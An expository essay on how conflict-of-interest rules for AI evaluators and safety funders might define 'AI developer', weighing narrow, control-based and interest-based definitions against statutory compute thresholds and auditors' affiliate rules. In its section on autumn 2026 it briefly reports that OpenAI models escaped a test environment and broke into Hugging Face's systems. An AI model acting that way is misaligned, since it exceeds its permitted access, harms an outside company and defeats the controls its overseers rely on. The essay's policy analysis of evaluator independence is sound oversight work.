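# Who counts as an AI developer, or as affiliated with one, under conflict-of-interest rules

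## Why conflict rules need a definition of "AI developer"

Conflict-of-interest rules in AI limit the ties that people may have to AI developers while they judge those developers' work or decide whom to pay for judging it. Outside evaluators, which test a company's models or review its safety practices, adopt such rules, as do some charities that fund AI safety research. The rules depend on a term such as "AI developer", "AI company" or "lab", which is easy to apply to a company that trains models but much harder to apply to an organisation that owns, governs or shares directors with such a company without training models itself.

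Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Donations provide most of its funding. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Suppose that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, offered METR a grant. The offer is hypothetical but plausible, since OpenAI has announced that the foundation will support independent testing and evaluations. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) put the foundation's planned giving across all causes at $1 billion over a year.

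People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether METR may accept the grant, because the answer depends on what "AI company" means. If it means the organisation that trains the models, the foundation is a charity like any other and METR may accept. If it also includes whoever controls that organisation, the grant is OpenAI's money and METR has to turn it down. The clause about employees doesn't settle the matter either. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, is moving to the foundation to lead its work on AI resilience, and somebody would have to decide whether a grant he recommends comes at the direction of a company employee.

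### Conflict of interest, in fact and in appearance

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For someone evaluating an AI model, the primary interest is an accurate finding. Secondary interests might be next year's grant, continued access to unreleased models, shares in the company that built the model, or a friend's job there.

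Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so saying that an evaluator has one does not accuse them of wrongdoing. People with a conflict often reply that others should judge their work and ignore their finances. The National Academies answer that most people who rely on a professional judgement cannot check it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. That is a real concern in AI, where much of the evidence is confidential. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, described transparency around evaluations as "quite poor overall" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

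Ambition and friendship can bias judgement, as money can. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, and the National Academies do not claim that it corrupts more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly says that disclosure and recusal (withdrawing from a decision) can manage financial conflicts, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Even a perfect definition of "AI developer" would therefore address only some of the pressures on an evaluator.

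Auditors divide independence into two parts. The first requires that nothing compromise the auditor's professional judgement. GAO, the US government's audit office, calls this independence of mind, though the more common name is independence in fact. The second, independence in appearance, requires that there be no circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that judgement.

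An undisclosed tie to an AI developer can take away outsiders' reason to assume that research is sound. This happened with FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning that may have been sound throughout. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of them, against about 2 percent for earlier models. It emerged only afterward that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that an agreement had barred Epoch AI from revealing this sooner, and that OpenAI already had many of the problems and solutions. The Decoder did not think that the secrecy undermined the quality of the benchmark. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch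 for it until Epoch AI had run its own test on problems it had held back.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was not actually independent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

The National Academies object to policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the wording suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody behaves badly. The objection is sound, and it explains why definitions matter so much. People drafting a rule cannot know what an evaluator is thinking, so they can only list circumstances that an outsider could observe, such as a grant, a shareholding or a former job, and say which organisations those circumstances must involve to count.

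### Who trains, who tests and who pays

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all qualify, though the exact definition varies across laws and policies. Outside evaluators examine the models and the company's safeguards. Funders pay for this work, or for broader research and policy work on AI safety. These roles are formally separate, but there is considerable exchange between them.

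Developers pay evaluators fees. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Developers also fund research. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created and oversees, through a grant administered by the philanthropic organisation Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI said the money would not influence which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A fund like this takes money from one source and passes it on to others. The evaluator METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders. Nothing indicates that OpenAI's money reaches METR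 by that route, but a rule against company money has to specify how far back anyone must trace it.

People also move from AI companies to the organisations that evaluate them. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, an Argentine news report. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that specialists who leave an AI company usually cannot sell their shares until some time has passed, so an evaluator may hire someone whose savings depend on the company it is testing.

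Developers also give METR free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent only if neither the developer nor the infrastructure supplier has undue influence over the methods or findings. In its classification of twelve African evaluation projects, a philanthropic grant counts as controlled by the evaluator for the funded period, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. Usage credits from a provider count as only partly under the evaluator's control.

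By that measure, a fixed grant from the OpenAI Foundation might constrain METR less than the free usage it already accepts. The comparison is a little unfair, since a grantee also hopes for renewal, and METR can replace a donor more easily than it can replace access to an unreleased model. Still, METR refuses such grants but accepts and discloses the free usage it needs. That policy reflects what is practicable as much as which tie does more to bias a finding.

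### Whose ties count, and what follows from them

Every conflict rule has to specify whose ties count and what happens when someone has one. The consequences can range from a ban, to recusal or a cap on the amount, to disclosure alone.

METR bans company money. Apollo Research allows it as payment for evaluations but refuses other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and it recuses any staff member with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. As with METR's ban, Apollo's rules raise the question of whether a company's controlling foundation counts as part of the organisation. Caps on the share of fees from one client are familiar from other kinds of auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that benchmarks in those fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's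 annual fees, but they doubt that those figures suit a field with so few clients.

A conflict-of-interest rule can cover many people and still impose mild consequences. An older draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, took this approach to ties between fund members and grant applicants. *Request for Feedback*, the post that presented the draft, favoured disclosing all relevant conflicts, with the trade-off that few of them should block a grant or force a fund member to withdraw completely. The draft still required recusal if a fund member was in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had ended one less than a year before.

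A rule can also coherently pair a narrow definition with a ban. For example, an evaluator could refuse all money from a company but accept it from the foundation that controls the company. So we can't judge how strict a rule is from the breadth of its definition without also knowing the consequence. If the OpenAI Foundation counts as a developer, a disclosure rule would require METR to add a sentence to its reports, while a ban would make it lose the grant. Much of the resistance to broad definitions assumes a ban, and some of it would probably fade if the rule required only disclosure.

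### Too narrow and too wide

A definition of "AI developer" that covers only the company training the models can miss other sources of influence. If an evaluator refuses a developer's money, the developer's parent organisation could offer funding instead, and the evaluator would have the same reason to be agreeable. This influence doesn't have to be intentional. Koivula and Tlaie argue that dependence on one client, equity, or the prospect of a later job can each weaken critical scrutiny without outright fraud.

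A definition that is too broad excludes people and money that the work needs. Many of the experts who could audit a frontier developer hold shares in one. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors, but that admitting them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and let others on the team hold it if they disclose it. A broad definition could even cover anyone who owns a stock-market index fund, since the fund may hold shares in several AI developers. The pool of potential auditors is already small. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with the right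 expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

The harm from a definition that is too narrow is harder to notice than the harm from one that is too broad. An evaluator that turns down a grant because of a broad rule knows what it lost, but if a narrow rule allows a conflict that makes its report slightly too favorable, the evaluator and its readers may never find out. A lack of complaints about a narrow rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule works.

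### The pressure of autumn 2026

Until 2026, defining "AI developer" for conflict-of-interest rules was a problem for specialists. In July of that year, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The document did not specify who would pay. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported this gap and the evaluators' sudden prominence. Lawmakers have begun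 to use the word "independent" too. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year for an independent audit (cited in Charnock and colleagues, 2026).

Observers soon raised doubts about the evaluators as well. Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either firm's press release. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, although METR takes no money from the company.

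In November OpenAI named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its outside assessors. The complaints this time were mostly about control over the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they spoke to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A better definition of "AI developer" would not address those complaints, but it would matter directly for the imagined grant, because METR would now be taking money from the body that controls a company it had agreed to assess.

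### Four places to put the line

There are four views on where to draw the line, and they lead to different outcomes for that grant. Under the narrow view, only the company that trains the models counts as a developer, so METR could accept. Under the control view, the company's affiliates also count, meaning any body that controls it, that it controls, or that is under the same control, so METR would have to refuse. The interest view adds anyone with a material interest, meaning a stake large enough to affect judgement even without control, so METR would have to refuse money from the foundation and perhaps from a wealthy early investor as well. Under the disclosure view, nobody is excluded for being affiliated, so METR could take the money if it disclosed the grant and kept safeguards around its work on OpenAI.

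## The narrow view: only the company that trains the model

Under the narrow view, only the organisation that trains the model is an AI developer, which is why METR could accept the OpenAI Foundation's grant. Most people who didn't know the definition was disputed would probably read the term that way.

This view is attractive mainly because outsiders can usually check who trained a model. A frontier training run occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, and the company normally announces the result. No reasonable person would dispute that Anthropic trained Claude, for example. Influence is much harder to judge, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a shareholder with 15 percent of the stock and a board seat has any real say over a company.

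The narrow view produces a short list of developers. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a federal draft bill of June 2026 would have covered. An evaluator's office manager could check a donor against a list like that without a lawyer, and donors would know whether the rule covered them before they offered anything.

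There is also a legal argument that a charity that owns part of a developer is a separate legal person. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and would breach them by running the charity for the benefit of the developer's other shareholders. On this argument, treating the charity's money as the developer's means presuming misconduct that nobody has shown.

### Definitions that lawmakers have already written

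Anyone drafting a narrow rule can borrow from AI safety laws, which have to specify whom they regulate. One example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. According to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that many operations to train it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

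New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same compute threshold, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The Act originally also used compute to decide which developers were large, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the New York definition excludes companies that only use, license or host other people's models, or build applications on them.

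The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning anyone who develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The European threshold is therefore a starting point for judging capability, unlike the American thresholds, which apply automatically.

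Three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, but its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains the most elaborate set of developer definitions in American legislation so far. It has three tiers, with a compute threshold that Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives as 10^26. Trahan has since announced a revision, but its full text was not yet public in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

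Two other proposals measure money differently. One is the regulatory framework Anthropic published in June 2026, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The other is the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It uses the cost of computing instead of operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

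| Law or proposal | Training test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | Large: over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | More than 10^26 operations | Large: same as California |
| AI Act (EU), systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
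| Anthropic's framework | "Very large models" | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

### How a model lands on one side of the line

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

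Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4 percent below California's. The company that trained it would be a provider of a systemic-risk model under the EU's rules but not a frontier developer under California's.

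The company in the example might not stay below California's threshold for long, because SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. It would reach the threshold after another 4 × 10^24 operations, about 4 percent of the original run. An outsider would have trouble telling whether it had done so, since the formula is not accurate to 4 percent and companies often keep the size of their models and datasets secret.

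The estimate also depends on the model's design, because the formula counts only the parameters used for each token, and many recent models use only a fraction of theirs. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold too.

The claim that training is a checkable fact therefore needs some qualification. It is usually obvious who trained a model, but the company may be the only one that knows whether the training passed a numerical threshold. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and, according to the text in AGORA, consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

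An evaluator writing a conflict rule can avoid most of this difficulty by naming the companies it means. It then doesn't need to know whether OpenAI's latest run took 10^26 operations or ten times that, but somebody has to keep the list up to date.

### A frontier that moves

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expected that more models could cross California's threshold over time and described the yearly review as a safeguard against the law's scope gradually widening. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

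That flexibility may be in the wrong direction. Better training methods let a company reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a dangerous model could come from a run below 10^26. The official would have to take such advances into account but could not lower the threshold in response.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defines frontier models by comparison with other models rather than by fixed numbers. Its launch announcement described them as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Forum later defined them more precisely as general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore still qualify if it trails the leader by several months, but not if it falls more than a year behind.

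The Forum's definition fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" better than a number from 2023 does, but it would work badly in a conflict rule. If a company's newest model is fourteen months behind the best, its employees still own shares and its managers still want favourable reports, perhaps more than ever. Yet an evaluator could then start taking the company's money, and would have to stop if the next model caught up. Evaluators would also need to agree on which benchmarks decide who is ahead, and developers have a stake in that decision.

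### Who counts when the case is hard

Google trains Gemini, so it appears on every plausible list of AI developers regardless of its investment in Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft are less clear cases. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also develops its own Nova models, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) mentions. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and began releasing its own MAI models in 2025.

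Suppose Amazon offers to fund an evaluator that tests Claude, and the evaluator's policy uses California's threshold. The evaluator must then refuse if Amazon trained any Nova model with more than 10^26 operations, and may accept otherwise. But the offer creates a conflict of interest because Amazon owns part of Anthropic, regardless of how much compute it used to train Nova. The narrow view leaves out that ownership, so it can give the right answer here only by coincidence.

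Nvidia supplies chips to most of the leading developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the September 2026 accord on AI with President Trump alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nvidia also trains models. Nemotron-4 340B, which it released in 2024, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That model would make Nvidia a developer under the European threshold but only a supplier under the Californian one, although few people who worry about Nvidia's money are worried about Nemotron.

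Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count as developers if their models pass the threshold. The EU exempts some open-source providers from paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. However, a strong model can fall well below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models when it came out at the end of 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

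An evaluator that copied either number into its conflict policy could therefore have taken DeepSeek's money while testing V3. To prevent this, the policy can also count whoever trained the model under test as a developer, however little compute they used. With that addition, the narrow view can cover small developers.

Firms that only fine-tune other companies' models are mostly outside the definitions. California's definition covers only developers that themselves used, or intended to use, the threshold amount of compute, and few fine-tuners come near it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For the 9.6 × 10^25-operation model above, the threshold would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that adapts an open model for hospitals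 would use a tiny fraction of that. It may still depend heavily on the original developer, for example through discounted access or an investment, but the definitions do not cover such ties.

The laws differ more on laboratories that have released nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would sell no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. SB 53 could cover such a laboratory from the day it began a large enough training run, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated" training and intends to use the required amount of compute. The EU's definition of a provider generally requires placing a model on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that an operator offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in,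 but the bill would probably not cover that incident because, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, OpenAI had not released the model involved.

A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue could spend billions of dollars and still fall outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, which require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so the same laboratory could qualify through spending alone.

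Government laboratories are an unusual case. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, though the AI Act excludes military and national security uses. SB 53 applies to a "person" and leaves open whether that includes a government agency. New York exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If a US national laboratory trained a frontier model, a conflict rule that counted every organisation training one might treat a university group with an ordinary federal research grant as developer-funded. A rule-writer would probably want to exempt government money unless the evaluator was testing the government's own model.

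### Safety duties and divided loyalty

These definitions work reasonably well for assigning safety duties, which is why legislators wrote them. The person who trains a model can test it, secure it and report accidents, so it makes sense to give them those duties. The revenue thresholds have a similar purpose. SB 53's findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier.

A conflict-of-interest rule has a different purpose, which is to identify people who would gain if an evaluator went easy on a model. Whether an organisation trains the model is a poor test of whether it would gain. A foundation that holds most of its wealth in one developer's shares could lose billions of dollars after a damning report, yet it would count as an outsider because it doesn't train the model. Revenue is an even worse test. A developer with no sales may need a favourable report more than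 a profitable developer does, since its next round of investment could depend on it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains both a narrow rule and a broader one. A large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Read literally, that ban would not cover a grant to the auditor from the foundation that controls the developer, because the foundation is a separate legal person. But organisations that assess the very largest developers would need a licence, and to get it they would have to show independence from "the artificial intelligence industry". That phrase is broad enough to include Nvidia, and perhaps the foundation.

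The drafters evidently thought those organisations needed to be independent of more than just developers. But they left "the artificial intelligence industry" undefined, so the Commerce Department would have to decide what it covers. Until the regulations appeared, an applicant could not know whether a donor's shares in a chip company would prevent it from getting a licence. A defender of the narrow view could fairly cite this uncertainty as a drawback of a broader rule.

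Defenders also reply that other laws already regulate charities. In the United States, federal tax law forbids a charity to let insiders profit from its assets, and state attorneys general can sue directors who misuse them. If the OpenAI Foundation used its grants to buy praise for OpenAI, it would risk breaking these rules. Defenders therefore argue that a conflict policy that excludes the foundation duplicates a job that regulators with subpoena powers can do better.

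Charity law does deter the crudest abuse, but it is meant to ensure that charities spend their money on charitable purposes, and a grant for rigorous testing of AI models plainly qualifies. A lawful grant with no strings and no improper motive would still give METR a reason to keep its donor happy. The law also makes the problem slightly worse, because directors have a duty to look after a charity's assets. If those assets are mostly shares in one developer, a conscientious director has a reason to want that developer to do well.

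The narrow view therefore works better for identifying who develops AI than for identifying whose money creates a conflict of interest. Any wider rule still has to define the developer, because nobody can identify a developer's affiliates without knowing who the developer is. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together with the developer's own, although it gives affiliates no duties just for being affiliated.

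## The control view: whoever governs the developer counts too

Under the control view, anyone who can appoint or dismiss a developer's directors counts as part of the developer. Because they can replace the people who run the company, they share responsibility for what it does, even if they never work on its models. A very negative evaluation would also reflect badly on whoever chose the managers.

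A rule that covered only the developer itself would block a grant from the developer but allow the same grant from its parent company, even if the same people had approved both. In practice, it would mainly catch donors who hadn't thought of paying through the parent.

The control view also keeps much of the narrow view's clarity, because documents such as share registers, charters and bylaws usually show who has control. Outsiders can't always see these documents, but an evaluator can ask a donor for them before accepting any money.

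### Up, down and sideways

California's SB 53 uses the standard legal wording for affiliates. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" a specified person, where "person" includes companies. An evaluator can apply this definition to a donor by checking whether the donor controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person or company.

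Under the control view, an evaluator that tests Google's Gemini models would have to treat money from Google's parent company, its subsidiaries and its sister companies as money from Google. The parent is Alphabet, which owns Google. The subsidiaries are the companies Google controls, such as YouTube. The sister companies include Waymo, the self-driving car company, which Google does not run but Alphabet also controls.

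SB 53 uses this definition only to add up revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a sister company with $250 million would together exceed the law's $500 million threshold, so the developer would count as large. The statute doesn't define "control", which matters much more when the affiliates are charities than when they are ordinary subsidiaries.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, does define control. Rule 1-02 of its Regulation S-X, which sets the rules for companies' financial statements, describes control as the power to decide, directly or through others, how a company is managed and what policies it follows (eCFR, *Form and Content of and Requirements for Financial Statements*). The power may come from voting shares, a contract or anything else.

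This definition is based on power, which can differ greatly from financial stake. If company A holds 60 percent of the votes in company B, and B holds 60 percent of the votes in a developer, A controls the developer because it can decide how B votes. If their financial stakes match their votes, A's share of the developer's profits is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. An investor entitled to 40 percent of the profits but no votes has a larger financial stake than A and no control.

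### What auditors have to count

The most developed version of the affiliate test comes from financial auditing. An auditor must be independent of the "audit client", and under the SEC's Rule 2-01 that term covers both the audited company and its affiliates. Most other countries' rules draw on an international code for accountants, which uses the term "related entity" rather than "affiliate". The professional body ACCA reprints that code in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

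The two sets of rules treat subsidiaries the same way but parent companies differently. The SEC also changed its rule on sister companies, effective June 2021.

| Body | SEC, until June 2021 | SEC, now | International code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of the client | Always counts | Always counts | Counts if the client is material to the parent |
| Subsidiary of the client | Always counts | Always counts | Always counts |
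| Sister company | Always counts | Counts if it and the client are both material to their controller | Same as the SEC's current rule |
| Body with significant influence over the client | Counts unless the client is immaterial to it | Same | Counts if it has a direct financial interest in the client that is material to it |
| Body over which the client has significant influence | Counts unless it is immaterial to the client | Same | Counts if the client has a direct financial interest in it that is material to the client |

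"Material" roughly means big enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. Regulation S-X defines it as covering matters about which "an average prudent investor ought reasonably to be informed", and gives no percentage.

A holding company worth $400 billion might own an AI developer worth $100 billion and a robotics firm worth $1 billion. The developer is clearly material to the holding company because it makes up a quarter of its value. The robotics firm, at a quarter of one percent, almost certainly isn't, so the developer's auditor no longer has to treat it as an affiliate, as was required before 2021.

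The SEC had practical reasons for the change. The Federal Register's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) explains that auditors had to identify and monitor their relationships with every sister company, even those unimportant to the controller. That was a lot of work when the controller was an investment firm with dozens of unrelated businesses.

An AI evaluator shouldn't copy the materiality condition for sister companies without considering what it measures. The condition compares the sister company with the controller, but the pressure on an evaluator depends on the grant's size relative to the evaluator's own budget. If the robotics firm gave $5 million to an evaluator that spends $20 million a year, the evaluator would get a quarter of its budget from a company that the auditors' rule doesn't count. Counting every sister company that offers money would be simpler. It would also take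 little work, since an evaluator with a handful of donors has far fewer relationships to check than a global accounting firm does.

The international code's full list of related entities applies automatically only when the client's securities trade publicly. For a private client, the automatic list covers only the entities the client controls, although auditors must still consider others if they have reason to think them relevant. An evaluator that copied only the automatic list could therefore leave out a privately held developer's parent, the entity that matters most under the control view.

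Auditors' rules also apply the control test to the auditor. Under Rule 2-01, an accounting firm includes its parents, subsidiaries and associated entities. The AI equivalent would be an evaluation team inside a larger consulting group that sells a developer's products. Accenture's work with Anthropic raises the question of whether such a team counts as affiliated with the developer. A policy that covered only the team's own contracts would miss the group's connection.

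Wide definitions can restrict the choice of auditor even in a profession as large as accounting. One company's audit committee chair complained that the independence restrictions left it with no choice (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). The SEC's staff are reviewing the rules, partly because private-equity firms have been buying into accounting firms. The chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied that the review aims to weaken the rules.

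A developer might also buy a donor whose grant an evaluator has already accepted. Under Rule 2-01, an auditor can remain independent after a client's merger if the relationship was proper when it began, the auditor deals with the problem promptly, and it already had procedures for spotting such deals. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule and return any unspent grant money.

Auditing rules are only a partial model for AI evaluators, because auditors take their fee from the company they audit. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company's board sets that fee. The independence rules restrict other ties to the client, such as investments, loans, jobs and many consulting services. Auditing therefore offers a tested definition of who belongs to the client, but no precedent for refusing all of the client's money. An evaluator like METR that does refuse it is stricter than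 an auditor.

### Influence that falls short of control

The bottom two rows of the table go beyond control. "Significant influence" is an accounting term for the ability to affect a company's operating and financial policies without being able to dictate them. US and international accounting standards presume that an investor with at least 20 percent of the votes has it, and that an investor with less does not. Evidence can overturn either presumption. An investor with 25 percent may have no influence if a single shareholder holds the other 75 percent and ignores its views. An investor with 15 percent may have significant influence if it has a board seat and supplies the company with essential technology.

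The SEC now prefers this kind of judgement to a fixed number in at least one setting. Its rules used to threaten an auditor's independence if the auditor borrowed from anyone who held more than 10 percent of a client's shares, which could include a broker that held them only for its customers. In 2019 the SEC's *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships* replaced the 10 percent test with one based on significant influence and applied it to the beneficial owners of the shares.

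Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it used the accounting method that applies when an investor has significant influence over a company. Under an AI conflict rule, a strict control test would not count Microsoft as an affiliate of OpenAI, because it could not direct the company, but the auditors' test would count it unless OpenAI was immaterial to Microsoft.

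Adding significant influence makes the rule harder to apply, because the 20 percent figure is only a starting point and a small evaluator has no accounting department to assess the other evidence. It also moves the rule somewhat closer to the interest view. People who prefer a control test because it is clear will probably want to leave significant influence out.

### Control without shareholders

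Many of the disputed donors in AI are nonprofits. These have no shareholders, so the obvious substitute for majority ownership is the power to choose the board. Federal rules already use this test. For example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, has rules in the eCFR that list the ability to direct the election of a majority of a company's "directors or trustees" as an example of control.

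A nonprofit's bylaws may let an outside body appoint or remove most of its directors. The nonprofit may also have members, who elect the board much as shareholders would. Some nonprofits have a single member, often another nonprofit, which controls the board completely. Hospital groups commonly work this way. At many other charities, the directors elect their own successors, so no outside body controls the charity, though the charity may control another organization.

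Financial accounts can help confirm who controls whom. Accounting rules often require an organisation that controls another to consolidate it, presenting both as if they were one organisation. PwC (2001) reproduces an SEC staff answer that discusses the definition of control alongside the condition for consolidation, a "controlling financial interest". If a donor is consolidated in a developer's accounts, an evaluator usually needs no further evidence that the developer controls it.

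For nonprofits, though, the absence of consolidation proves much less. Under US standards, a nonprofit normally has to consolidate another if it is the other's sole member, or if it has both a majority of the votes on the other's board and an economic interest in it. Broadly, the first has an economic interest if the other holds significant resources for the first's purposes or if the first is responsible for the other's debts. If the first has an economic interest but its control comes from a contract, consolidation is optional. Otherwise, the standards forbid consolidation when a nonprofit has board control without an economic interest, or an economic interest without control.

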